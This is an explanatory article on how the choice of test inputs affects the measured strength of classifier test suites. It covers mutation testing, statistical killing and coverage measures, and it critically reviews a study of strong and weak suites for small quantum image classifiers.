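# Strong and weak test suites for classifiers: how the choice of inputs changes the faults they expose

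## How a classifier's test suite can be strong or weak

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a scanned digit as one of the numbers 0 to 9, or a computer file as "malicious" or "harmless". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are trained on labelled examples rather than programmed with explicit rules. Developers check a trained classifier on a test suite, a set of inputs that have known correct labels and were not used in training. They report its accuracy, the share of those inputs that it labels correctly.

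A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the test suite as well as on the classifier. A suite is strong if a defective classifier would probably fail on some of its inputs, and weak if a defective classifier could easily pass. Software engineers call this strength "test adequacy". They have proposed several measures of it, and they check these measures by building suites of assumed quality and comparing the scores.

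### Confidence and the decision boundary

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The last layer produces one score per class, and a final step, usually a function called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 2 and 0 for two classes become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

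A classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. High confidence does not prove that the prediction is correct, since a network can assign 0.99 to the wrong class.

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own predicted class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. At the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability. With only two classes, that probability, the classifier's confidence, is exactly 0.5 on the boundary and rises as one class becomes more likely than the other. With ten classes, confidence is a less reliable sign of closeness to the boundary, because a confidence of 0.5 can mean that the runner-up has 0.49 or that the other nine classes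 share the remaining half. Researchers still use low confidence as a sign that an input lies near the boundary, because the true distance is hard to compute in so many dimensions. *QuanForge* (Shao, Xia and Zhao, 2026), a study of small quantum classifiers, does this and treats high-confidence inputs as far from the boundary.

### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose a classifier gets 99 per cent of easy inputs right and 60 per cent of hard ones. The same classifier will have an accuracy of 95.1 per cent on a suite with nine easy inputs for every hard one, and 79.5 per cent on a suite with equal numbers of each.

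In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test suites for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger and more varied collection), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where one of the best classifiers went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The newest classifiers lost less accuracy than the older ones, which suggests that the drop did not come from years of tuning to the old test images, since that should have affected the newest classifiers most. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the original ImageNet accuracies came back almost exactly. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed, so the old suites remained useful for comparing classifiers, but they were a poor guide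 to how often any of them would be wrong on slightly harder pictures.

Counting mispredictions, which are inputs the classifier assigns to the wrong class, can also overstate the number of faults, because a single underlying fault can produce hundreds of them. Programmers can't trace a fault in a neural network to a line of code as they can in ordinary software, so researchers estimate the number of faults by clustering similar mispredicted inputs and counting each cluster as one fault.

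In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) estimated how many distinct faults caused the mispredictions of several image classifiers. They described each mispredicted image by 512 visual features plus its correct and predicted classes, compressed these descriptions, and grouped them with a clustering algorithm that discards isolated points. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, made 9,270 mispredictions across its training and test images, and these formed 85 clusters. A CIFAR-10 classifier made 2,880 mispredictions, which formed 187 clusters. By this estimate, the classifier with fewer errors had more than twice as many distinct faults. The counts depend on the clustering algorithm's settings, and the researchers call them an approximation. To check the clusters, they retrained classifiers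 on most of the images in a cluster and tested them on the rest, reasoning that if the errors shared a cause, retraining on some of the images should improve predictions on the others.

### Mutants

Nobody has a full list of a real classifier's faults, so testers often plant defects of their own. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a tool might change a plus sign to a minus sign in a copy of a program and then run the tests on the copy. The altered copy is called a mutant. A test kills the mutant if it exposes the change, and a suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it kills. A suite that misses many planted defects will presumably miss many real ones.

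*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) brought this method to neural networks and described two ways to make a mutant. A tester can delete or mislabel some of the training data, or leave out a layer of the network, and then retrain the network to produce the mutant. Alternatively, the tester can alter a trained network directly by adding random noise to the weights, silencing a neuron or swapping two neurons in a layer. The literature calls these pre-training and post-training mutants.

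The choice between pre-training and post-training mutants is mostly a trade-off between realism and computing time. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared both kinds with real bugs from four public collections. Inputs that exposed a pre-training mutant were more likely to expose the corresponding real bug as well. But pre-training mutants require retraining, which is slow. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, timed a mutation analysis of one small digit classifier at under 49 minutes with post-training mutants and over 123 hours with pre-training ones. They argue that a mutant need not resemble a human mistake as long as the mutation score predicts how many faults a suite will find. If they are right, the usefulness of post-training mutants has to be tested by experiment and can't be judged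 from their realism alone.

Some mutants don't help measure a suite's strength, either because they behave so much like the original classifier that no suite can tell them apart (equivalent mutants) or because they are so badly damaged that any suite can detect them (trivial mutants). The useful range between the two can be narrow. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, made mutants of an MNIST classifier by deleting training images of one digit. Their largest suite detected the damage only once 75 per cent of those images were gone, and every suite they tried detected it at 90 per cent.

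### Rules for killing a mutant

Ma and colleagues began with the simplest rule, single-input killing, under which a suite kills a mutant if the mutant mislabels at least one test input that the original labels correctly. A large suite satisfies this rule too easily, so they also counted kills by class. A suite kills a mutant-class pair if the mutant mislabels at least one input of that class that the original labels correctly. The class-level mutation score is the fraction of all mutant-class pairs that the suite kills.

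An example from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues shows how far the two scores can differ. A suite holds four images of handwritten digits whose correct labels are 3, 5, 3 and 7, and the original classifier gets all four right. One mutant mislabels the first two images and another mislabels all four, so the suite kills both and the plain mutation score is 1. The class-level score counts pairs of a mutant and a digit it mislabels. The first mutant mislabels images of 3 and 5, and the second mislabels images of 3, 5 and 7. That makes five pairs out of a possible twenty (two mutants times ten digits), a score of 0.25. The score is low mainly because the suite lacks the other seven digits. A suite with images of only three digits could score at most 0.3 here.

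A third formula calculates the share of mutants whose answer differs from the original's for each input, then averages those shares. The same four images score 0.75 on it. Every input that leaves a mutant unexposed lowers the score, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues note that entire test sets scored between 0.059 and 0.33 in earlier work that used this formula. A mutation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it.

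A deeper weakness of single-input killing is that a label can change by chance. Training involves random steps, so two networks trained from the same code on the same data will disagree on some inputs even though neither has a defect. Jahangirova and Tonella concluded that one changed label is no evidence of damage. Altering a trained network can have equally erratic results. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) applied the same alteration twice to one digit classifier and got two mutants whose accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

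Jahangirova and Tonella's remedy was statistical killing. The tester produces about twenty copies each of the original and the mutant, measures every copy's accuracy on the suite, and compares the two groups of accuracies. The suite kills the mutant if the p-value is below 0.05 and Cohen's d is at least 0.2. A p-value below 0.05 means that a gap at least this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the mutation had no effect. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread between copies, and 0.2 is the conventional border between a negligible and a small effect.

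For example, suppose twenty copies of the original average 97.0 per cent accuracy and twenty copies of the mutant average 96.8. If accuracies typically vary by 0.4 points from copy to copy, d is 0.5 and the p-value is about 0.12, so the mutant survives. If they typically vary by only 0.2 points, d is 1 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the mutant is dead.

Studies differ over the threshold for d. *Deep4ge* (2026), a study of faults in training, sets it at 0.5 and uses fifteen runs. The choice of threshold rarely affects the result, because a p-value below 0.05 already requires a d of about 0.6 with twenty copies on each side and about 0.7 with fifteen. The number of copies has much more influence on which mutants die.

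Statistical killing also has its own scores. Shao and colleagues apply the test separately to the inputs of each class and count pairs of mutant and class, as in the class-level score. DeepCrime, a tool that makes pre-training mutants, instead scores a suite by how severe a defect must be before the suite detects it. Kim and colleagues give the example of noise in the training data. If the training set, used as a test, kills every mutant with noise in at least 30 per cent of the data, and the test suite kills only those with noise in at least 50 per cent, the score is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

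### A boundary that moves

A one-dimensional example shows why some inputs expose a mutant and others do not. Suppose each input is a number between −1 and 1. The original classifier has its decision boundary at 0. It labels negative numbers A and positive numbers B, and it is always right. A mutant has its boundary at 0.3. Both classifiers label −0.5 as A and 0.8 as B, but the original labels 0.1 as B and the mutant labels it A. They disagree only on inputs between 0 and 0.3, so a suite with no inputs in that range cannot kill the mutant by the single-input rule, however many inputs it has.

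Suppose the original also outputs probabilities, and its probability for B at the point x is 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). This is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.82 at 0.3, so every input that exposes the mutant has a confidence below 0.82. A tester who keeps only inputs with confidence above 0.9 discards everything between −0.44 and 0.44, including every input that exposes the mutant. The same suite would still catch a cruder mutant with its boundary at 0.6, because of the inputs between 0.44 and 0.6.

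The class of the inputs also matters. Every input in the strip belongs to B, so a suite of only A inputs would miss the mutant, and even a perfect suite could kill only one of the mutant's two classes.

Ma and colleagues draw the same picture in two dimensions and conclude that the closer an input lies to the boundary, the more mutants it is likely to kill. This holds for mutants that shift the existing boundary a little. But a mutation could also cause wrong answers in a region far from the boundary, such as around −0.9, where the original's confidence is 0.99. Low-confidence inputs would miss that fault.

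### Difficulty and number

Under single-input killing, the difficulty of the inputs and their number combine in a simple way. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen input changes from a correct label to a wrong one under a given mutant. One input misses the mutant with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the suite kills the mutant with probability

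1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the one-dimensional example, inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 land in the strip 15 per cent of the time, so p is 0.15. Restricting them to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 doubles p to 0.30. Mutants of real classifiers are often harder to expose. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, mutants misclassified on average between 0.13 and 17.2 per cent of the inputs that the original classifier had classified correctly, depending on the classifier, the suite and the kind of mutant.

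If each input has probability p = 0.01 of changing label under the mutant, a suite of n = 100 inputs kills the mutant with probability 0.63, and a suite of 50 does so with probability 0.39. Using 50 inputs that are twice as likely to change label raises the latter probability to 0.64. When p is small, the probability of killing the mutant depends roughly on the product of p and n, so a suite can use harder inputs instead of more inputs.

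With 500 inputs, the probability of detecting this mutant is already above 0.99, so cutting a suite from 10,000 inputs to 5,000 would make no visible difference. The cut could matter only for mutants with a much smaller p. Researchers who study random testing of ordinary software call the probability of at least one detection the P-measure. A formula in *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) gives the number of tests needed for an even chance of a detection, which is 69 when p is 0.01.

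Counting kills by class slows this saturation. A hundred inputs spread evenly over ten classes give each class ten, so if p is 0.01 throughout, the mutant is killed for any given class with a probability of only about 0.10. The class-level score can therefore still rise at suite sizes where the plain score is close to its maximum.

Two cautions apply to the formula. A suite full of near-duplicates, such as five rotated copies of one photograph, is weaker than its size suggests because its inputs are not independent. Retraining also changes which inputs expose a mutant, so *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) estimates a killing probability for each input, which is the share of retrained copies of the mutant that the input exposes.

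The formula does not describe statistical killing, which compares average accuracies. An extra input can make the difference between those averages less clear, whereas under the single-input rule it can only help. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, showed this with twenty copies each of an MNIST classifier and a mutant with an altered training setting. They enlarged the suite in steps of 100 inputs and found cases in which 800 inputs killed the mutant and 900 did not.

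They attribute the reversal to added inputs that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, which narrow the gap in accuracy. But if every copy of both classifiers labels the new inputs correctly, the gap and the spread between copies shrink in the same proportion, so neither d nor the p-value changes. Instead, inputs on which copies disagree at random can undo a kill, because they add spread without adding to the gap.

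Kim and colleagues propose running the statistical test on each input separately instead. If 17 of 20 copies of the original classifier label an input correctly and only 11 of 20 copies of the mutant do, the p-value is 0.082 and the input does not kill the mutant. If 18 copies of the original are correct, the p-value is 0.031 and the input kills it. A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its inputs does, so a killed mutant stays killed when inputs are added.

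### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Two other measures do without mutants and record what happens inside the network as it processes the suite. Neither needs the correct labels.

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in the suite activates, where a neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the measure and illustrates it with a toy network of eight neurons. A picture of a red car activates five of them, for a coverage of 5/8, or 0.625. Adding a second picture would raise the coverage to 0.75 if it activated a sixth neuron, but would leave it unchanged if it activated only the same five. The measure is based on ordinary software testing, where engineers record how much of a program's code their tests have run.

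Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, record an input's activation trace, the list of outputs it produces in a chosen set of neurons, and compare it with the traces of the training inputs. The likelihood version of the measure estimates the density of training traces around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so an input whose trace lies in a sparse region gets a high value.

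The distance version of surprise divides one distance by another. The first is from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same predicted class, and the second is from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class. Distances of 2 and 8 give a surprise of 0.25, while 6 and 8 give 0.75. The higher value suggests an input closer to the border between classes.

To measure a whole suite, the researchers divide the range of surprise values into equal intervals and report the share of intervals that contain at least one input, which they call surprise coverage. The range needs an upper limit because an input can have an arbitrarily high surprise value and still be useless. For example, a traffic sign would have a high surprise value for a classifier of animal photographs, but would reveal little about how well it recognises animals.

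## Seven altered suites compared on the same classifiers

Shao and colleagues built a reference suite and seven altered suites for each classifier, then scored all eight against the same mutants. They called the four altered suites with harder inputs strong, and the three with easier, unbalanced or fewer inputs weak. They expected the strong suites to score above the reference and the weak ones below it.

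### Quantum neural networks

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. It can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and measuring it gives one or the other with probabilities that depend on the combination. Quantum programs consist of operations called gates, which change these probabilities or entangle qubits, so that their measurement results become linked. In a quantum neural network, the first gates load an image into the qubits, further gates process it, and measurements produce the output. Many gates rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle, and training sets these angles much as it sets the weights of an ordinary network. Each measurement gives only a 0 or a 1, so the output is an average over many runs of the network. This average varies from one prediction to the next, so a network can label the same image differently on two occasions without having a defect.

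Shao and colleagues took 1,000 measurements for each prediction. By their calculation, this keeps all the outputs within 0.05 of their true values in at least 95 per cent of predictions. They simulated the quantum circuits on ordinary computers.

The classifiers use four circuit designs. Quantum circuit learning (QCL, 150 gates) repeats the same block of gates. The quantum convolutional neural network (QCNN, 134 gates) and the hierarchical circuit quantum classifier (HCQC, 64 gates) narrow the circuit stage by stage. The data re-uploading neural network (DRNN, 120 gates) loads the pixels several times, with trainable gates in between. The DRNN has six qubits and takes images of 8 by 8 pixels, while the others have eight qubits and take images of 16 by 16. Eight qubits are enough for the 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 image because a quantum state has a separate number, called an amplitude, for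 each of the 2^8 = 256 patterns that eight bits can form.

All four designs learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 in MNIST, and T-shirts from trousers in FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. QCL and QCNN also learned a three-class task from each set, making twelve pairs of design and task. Accuracy was at least 99 per cent for telling 0 from 1 and between 89 and 95 per cent on the other tasks.

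### How the researchers built the suites

The reference suite holds 100 random images per class, or 200 for a two-class task and 300 for a three-class one. Shao and colleagues kept only images that the original classifier labels correctly, and they applied the same rule to the strong suites. Any image that a mutant mislabels is therefore one the original labels correctly. The original also has 100% accuracy on both the reference suite and the strong suites, so its accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

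The low-confidence suite consists of images that the classifier labels correctly but with low confidence. The augmented suite contains images that the researchers shifted, rotated, cropped, brightened, darkened, blurred, sharpened or speckled with noise. For the out-of-distribution suite, they replaced half of the reference images with images from classes absent from training. For example, a classifier trained only on 0s and 1s might receive a 7.

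The adversarial suite replaced half of the reference images with images altered by the fast gradient sign method. This attack estimates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the correct label less likely, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction.

The strong suites differ in how many difficult images they contain, as well as in type. The researchers mention replacing half of the images only for the out-of-distribution and adversarial suites, so the other two strong suites apparently consist entirely of difficult images. An adversarial suite has 50 altered images per class, while a low-confidence suite would have 100 difficult ones.

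Among the weak suites, the high-confidence suite keeps only images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Shao and colleagues give no cut-offs for high or low confidence, so it is unclear how extreme these images were. In the skewed suite, one class outnumbers each of the others by ten to one, which gives about 182 images of one class and 18 of the other in a suite of 200, or 250, 25 and 25 in a suite of 300. Ma and colleagues tried a similar imbalance on ordinary networks in 2018. The small suite is half the size of the reference suite and is the only one that differs from it in size.

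### Which mutants counted

The researchers made mutants with QuanForge, a tool they wrote that alters a trained circuit in nine ways. It can add, delete, replace or move a gate, connect it to a different qubit, or add or remove a qubit that controls it. It can also add random noise to a gate's angle, reverse the angle's sign, or swap the angles of two gates. Each mutant has one kind of alteration, which the tool applies to a chosen share of the gates. The search starts at 25 per cent, or 16 of the HCQC's 64 gates.

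Two mutants with the same share of altered gates can behave very differently, so each batch has to pass a stability check. The tool divides the standard deviation of the batch's accuracies by their mean and by the square root of the number of mutants, and accepts the batch if the result is below 0.05. If the accuracies average 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, a batch of ten mutants scores 0.053 and fails, but a batch of twenty scores 0.037 and passes. The check therefore mainly requires more mutants when their accuracies vary a lot, and does not make the mutants alike. If the batch still fails after about ten rounds of additions, the tool alters fewer gates and tries again.

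Each mutant must also be killed by the statistical test, run on repeated predictions for the training images, and have an average accuracy of at least 75 per cent on those images. The accuracy requirement rules out trivial mutants. Shao and colleagues do not report how many predictions they used or their thresholds for the p-value and Cohen's d.

If altering a given share of gates yields killable mutants, the tool tries a smaller share; otherwise, it tries a larger one. It therefore collects many mutants near the limit of what the training images can detect. These mild mutants probably shift the decision boundary only slightly, so inputs near the boundary should have their greatest advantage in detecting them.

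A follow-up check on QCL with T-shirts and trousers fits this suspicion. When the researchers lowered the accuracy floor for mutants from 75 to 60 per cent, the high-confidence suite scored 0.60 and the reference 0.74. When they raised the floor to 95 per cent, which left only the mildest mutants, the scores were 0.22 and 0.61. Restricting a suite to confident inputs seems to lower its score much less when the defects are large.

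Scoring is by class, so a suite earns one of two available points if a mutant mislabels enough 0s but no 1s. Since a killable mutant may affect only one class, the highest attainable score can be well below 1, and a score of 0.64 does not mean that a suite missed 36 per cent of what it could have found. The score of the training images would show roughly what the maximum is for each classifier, but the researchers do not report it.

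They chose statistical killing partly because they expected single-input killing to be too generous. *Efficient Mutation Testing of Quantum Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives some support for that. In it, Andrews and Mishra applied the single-input rule to three eight-qubit image classifiers, using suites of at most 20 correctly labelled images. These suites killed every mutant with an added, deleted or replaced gate, so a harder suite could not have scored better on those mutants.

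Suites do not always score so high under this rule. When Andrews and Mishra changed the angles in a layer of the same classifiers, the suites killed only 8 to 23 per cent of the mutants. On classifiers of tabular data, such as flower measurements, adding, deleting and replacing gates gave scores between 4 and 57 per cent.

### The scores

The table gives the mutation scores that Shao and colleagues report, averaged over all nine kinds of alteration and rounded to three decimals. The last row is the plain average of the twelve rows above it.

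| Task and design | Reference | High confidence | Skewed | Small | Low confidence | Out of distribution | Augmented | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, QCL | 0.759 | 0.552 | 0.696 | 0.666 | 0.837 | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Two digits, QCNN | 0.733 | 0.486 | 0.629 | 0.643 | 0.782 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.768 |
| Two digits, HCQC | 0.652 | 0.308 | 0.510 | 0.549 | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
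| Two digits, DRNN | 0.625 | 0.451 | 0.591 | 0.554 | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.695 | 0.825 |
| Three digits, QCL | 0.612 | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.684 | 0.678 | 0.671 |
| Three digits, QCNN | 0.743 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.663 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.716 |
| Two garments, QCL | 0.645 | 0.400 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.657 | 0.705 | 0.681 | 0.719 |
| Two garments, QCNN | 0.588 | 0.307 | 0.536 | 0.585 | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.642 | 0.655 |
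| Two garments, HCQC | 0.647 | 0.301 | 0.616 | 0.621 | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.701 | 0.661 |
| Two garments, DRNN | 0.632 | 0.353 | 0.553 | 0.584 | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.689 | 0.779 |
| Three garments, QCL | 0.559 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.593 | 0.607 | 0.601 | 0.608 |
| Three garments, QCNN | 0.512 | 0.305 | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.565 | 0.502 | 0.565 | 0.575 |
| Average | 0.642 | 0.400 | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.715 |

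The researchers are right about the weak suites. All 36 of their scores are below the reference score in the same row, though the small suite comes within 0.003 of it for the QCNN on two garments. The high-confidence suite has the lowest score in all twelve rows, usually by a wide margin.

The paper's claim that the strong suites "have consistently achieved higher mutation scores" is overstated. Three of their 48 scores are below the reference, each by less than 0.03. These are the adversarial suite's score for the QCNN on the three-class digit task, and the out-of-distribution suite's scores for the HCQC on the two-class garment task and the QCNN on the three-class garment task. The low-confidence and augmented suites beat the reference in every row.

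Of the four strong suites, the adversarial suite ranks first five times, the out-of-distribution suite four times and the augmented suite three times. Some of these leads are negligible, such as the adversarial suite's lead of 0.001 for QCL on three garments. Its leads of 0.06 and 0.04 on the two DRNN tasks are more convincing. The low-confidence suite never ranks first and comes last in seven rows.

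Removing uncertain inputs changed the score far more than adding them. The high-confidence suite averages 0.24 below the reference, and the low-confidence suite only 0.05 above it. This is probably because 100 random images per class already include some near the boundary, and these kill many of the mutants that adding more would kill. The high-confidence suite has no images near the boundary but still scored 40 per cent of the points, so many mutants must also mislabel images that the original classifier labels with confidence.

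The skewed suite scores below the small suite in ten of the twelve rows, although it has twice as many images. This is probably because class-level scoring counts each class equally, and a two-class skewed suite has only about 18 images of the rarer class, compared with 50 in the small suite.

It may also matter which class is rare. In a separate analysis, Shao and colleagues found that mutants with alterations early in the circuit tended to classify 0s as 1s. A suite with few 0s would have more trouble detecting that than a suite with few 1s. The researchers do not say which class they made larger.

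The main results have no error bars, but the checks of the mutant filters give a rough idea of how stable the scores are, because they include new results for two classifiers at the same filter settings as the main experiment. For QCL on two digits, the high-confidence suite scored 0.39 in the checks, compared with 0.55 in the main results. For QCL on two garments, the reference scored 0.53, compared with 0.64. The researchers do not explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the differences between strong suites.

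In both cases, however, the four suites they rescored stayed in the same order (high-confidence, reference, low-confidence, augmented), so the order seems more trustworthy than the exact scores. With the accuracy floor at 90 per cent, though, the low-confidence suite scored slightly below the reference, at 0.655 against 0.667. That check used 42 mutants and two classes, so the difference was a single point out of 84.

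### Why low-confidence suites trail the other strong suites

Shao and colleagues noticed that low-confidence suites often score below the other strong suites. They attribute this to low-confidence images being naturally far from the decision boundary, while the other suites are artificially harder. This contradicts their own definition of the low-confidence suite as inputs close to the boundary, which is also the reason they advise developers to collect ambiguous, low-confidence images. The explanation can't be right as written, though the error may be a simple slip.

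A better explanation may be that the collection had too few suitable images. A low-confidence suite can include only images already in the collection, whereas augmentation and attacks can produce new ones. If this explanation is right, the low-confidence suite should have done worst on the easiest tasks, where difficult images are scarcest. The scores weakly support this. On the two-digit tasks, where accuracy was at least 99 per cent, the low-confidence suite trailed the best strong suite by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.04 on the other tasks, but this comparison rests on only four rows against eight.

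The strong suites could also differ in the directions from which their images approach the boundary, which could matter because a boundary in 256 dimensions can shift in one place and not in another. Low-confidence images might cluster around a few kinds of ambiguous digit, while an augmented suite with seven or eight kinds of distortion might spread more widely. The researchers did not measure this, but it would explain an augmented suite beating a low-confidence one even if its images were further from the boundary on average.

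### Labels for images from unseen classes

A classifier whose only classes are 0 and 1 cannot label a picture of a 7 correctly. *TrustLoRA* (2025), a study of how to detect a classifier's failures, defines inputs from new classes as belonging to none of the known ones. Yet Shao and colleagues state that the original classifier labels the images in their strong suites correctly, and their mutation score requires every image to belong to a known class. They do not say what label they gave to an image from an unseen class.

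They may have treated the original classifier's answer as correct. In that case, if the original calls the 7 a 1 and a mutant calls it a 0, the mutant has made an "error", although neither answer is better. The score would then measure how much the mutant's behaviour differs from the original's. This is useful for detecting changes in the circuit, but it does not show that the mutant would make more mistakes on real 0s and 1s.

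Another possibility is that they assigned each unseen image to one of the known classes and kept those to which the classifier gave the same label. A correct answer would then be a coincidence, and *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) warns that a coincidentally correct label does not make a prediction trustworthy. Under either reading, the out-of-distribution suite's average of 0.71 is not directly comparable with the low-confidence suite's 0.69, because only the low-confidence suite is certain to consist of images with a true label. The wider question of whether inputs without a valid label belong in a test suite also arises for some augmented images.

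The researchers also do not say which unseen classes they used, and the choice could matter a lot. A classifier of T-shirts and trousers might place a dress near the boundary between the two but label a pullover as a T-shirt with full confidence. Images like the pullover would add little, which could explain why two of the three strong scores below the reference belong to out-of-distribution suites.

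### Keeping only the failed attacks

An adversarial attack succeeds when it changes the classifier's answer. Shao and colleagues kept only the images that the original classifier still labelled correctly, so their adversarial suite excludes successful attacks and cannot be used to measure how easily that classifier is fooled. The attack moved some of the remaining images towards the decision boundary but not across it.

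The one-dimensional classifier from the previous section shows the effect. Its class B inputs range evenly from 0 to 1, its boundary is at 0, and a mutant has its boundary at 0.3. Without an attack, 30 per cent of the B inputs expose the mutant. If an attack moves every B input 0.3 towards the boundary, those that began below 0.3 cross it, and the tester discards them. The rest range from 0 to 0.7, and 43 per cent of them expose the mutant. An attack twice as strong leaves only inputs between 0 and 0.4, and 75 per cent of those expose it.

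Even failed attacks can strengthen a suite, by an amount that depends on how far the attack moves each input. The researchers report a step setting of 50 for estimating the direction of the attack, but not how much they changed the pixels. Without that number, we can conclude little about attacks in general from the adversarial suite ranking first in the averages. It might have fallen behind the augmented suite with a weaker attack, or led by more with a stronger one.

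An attack can also fail because it pushes an image in a useless direction. The researchers estimated the direction from the classifier's outputs, which vary with every set of measurements, so some estimates were probably poor. The altered image can end up no closer to the boundary, or even farther from it, and it passes the selection easily because its label does not change. A suite with many such images would gain little from the attack. This might be why the adversarial suite did worse than the reference for the QCNN on three digits, though the researchers don't explain that result.

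### Measurement noise near the boundary

Selecting correctly labelled images is harder when labels can change between predictions. For example, a circuit with one output qubit might label an image "1" if more than half of 1,000 measurements give 1. The label would be wrong less than once in a thousand predictions if the true probability of a 1 is 0.55, but about a quarter of the time if it is 0.51.

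Casas, Bonet-Monroig and Pérez-Salinas (2024), in *The role of data-induced randomness in quantum machine learning classification tasks*, give a general rule for two-class quantum classifiers. With M measurements, the label is right with probability at least 1 − δ if the true output is on the correct side of the threshold by at least

√(ln(2/δ) / (2M)).

For 1,000 measurements and a probability of 95 per cent, this margin is 0.043. Halving it takes four times as many measurements. The rule is cautious, because images inside the margin may still get the right label most of the time, but it marks a strip around the boundary where a single prediction is unreliable. Low-confidence suites draw their images from in and around this strip.

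The original suite may therefore not keep scoring 100 per cent. If Shao and colleagues selected images using one prediction, some low-confidence images passed by chance. A suite containing only images with a true probability of 0.51 would start at 100 per cent and average about 75 per cent when the same classifier labelled it again.

The noise also affects which mutants die. Suppose a mutant permanently mislabels two of the 100 images in one class. If the original labels all 100 with high confidence, its accuracy is 100 per cent in every round of predictions and the mutant's is 98 per cent. Neither varies, so in principle the statistical test kills the mutant. If the images are so close to the boundary that each has a one-in-four chance of a wrong label, accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4 points between rounds. A two-point drop is less than half of that, and with twenty rounds for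 each model the mutant would usually survive.

On the other hand, a very small shift in probability can change how often images this close to the boundary are misclassified. If a mutant lowers the true probability from 0.51 to 0.505 for every image in the class, the error rate rises from about a quarter to more than a third, which the test would easily detect. The same shift would not change the label of an image at 0.9. Measurement noise can therefore weaken a low-confidence suite against mutants that change a few labels and strengthen it against mutants that shift every output slightly. Simulators can calculate a circuit's exact output without sampling, so repeating the experiment with exact outputs could show which effect is larger.

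Real quantum computers add hardware errors to this sampling noise. Shao and colleagues simulated several kinds of hardware error in a smaller version of the HCQC on two digits, inserting them at random positions with a probability of 1 per cent. They sorted the mutants into five groups by type of alteration. In every group, the high-confidence suite scored lowest (0.13 to 0.38), the adversarial suite scored highest (0.86 to 0.95), and all the strong suites scored above the reference.

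The weak suites were less predictable under these conditions. For mutants with altered angles, the skewed suite scored 0.59 and the small suite 0.56, both above the reference's 0.54, even though they were designed to be weak. Strong suites still beat weak ones, as the researchers report.

### Few qubits and few classes

Eight of the twelve rows come from two-class tasks, and telling a 0 from a 1 is one of the easiest image classification tasks. In *Experimental evidence of generalization in quantum machine learning in small-data regime* (2026), a quantum network with 45 adjustable parameters did well on a two-class digit task after training on as few as ten images. On tasks this easy, most random images are probably far from the boundary between the classes, so a harder suite has plenty of room to do better.

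The advantage of the strong suites already shrinks with three classes. For QCL and QCNN, the two designs tested on both kinds of task, the best strong suite beat the reference by an average of 0.10 with two classes and 0.05 with three. The high-confidence suite was 0.24 below the reference with two classes and 0.20 below with three. The number of classes may not be the cause. Most of the three-class classifiers were less accurate to begin with, and the same accuracy floor of 75 per cent applied to all, so their mutants had to stay closer to the original. Still, the results give little reason to expect the same gaps with ten classes.

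Larger quantum classifiers exist. *Domain-Aware Quantum Circuit for QML* (Singh, Pellegrini and Merz, 2025) trained a 16-qubit circuit with 512 adjustable angles on a simulator and ran it on an IBM quantum computer. *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used 12 qubits to classify all ten digits.

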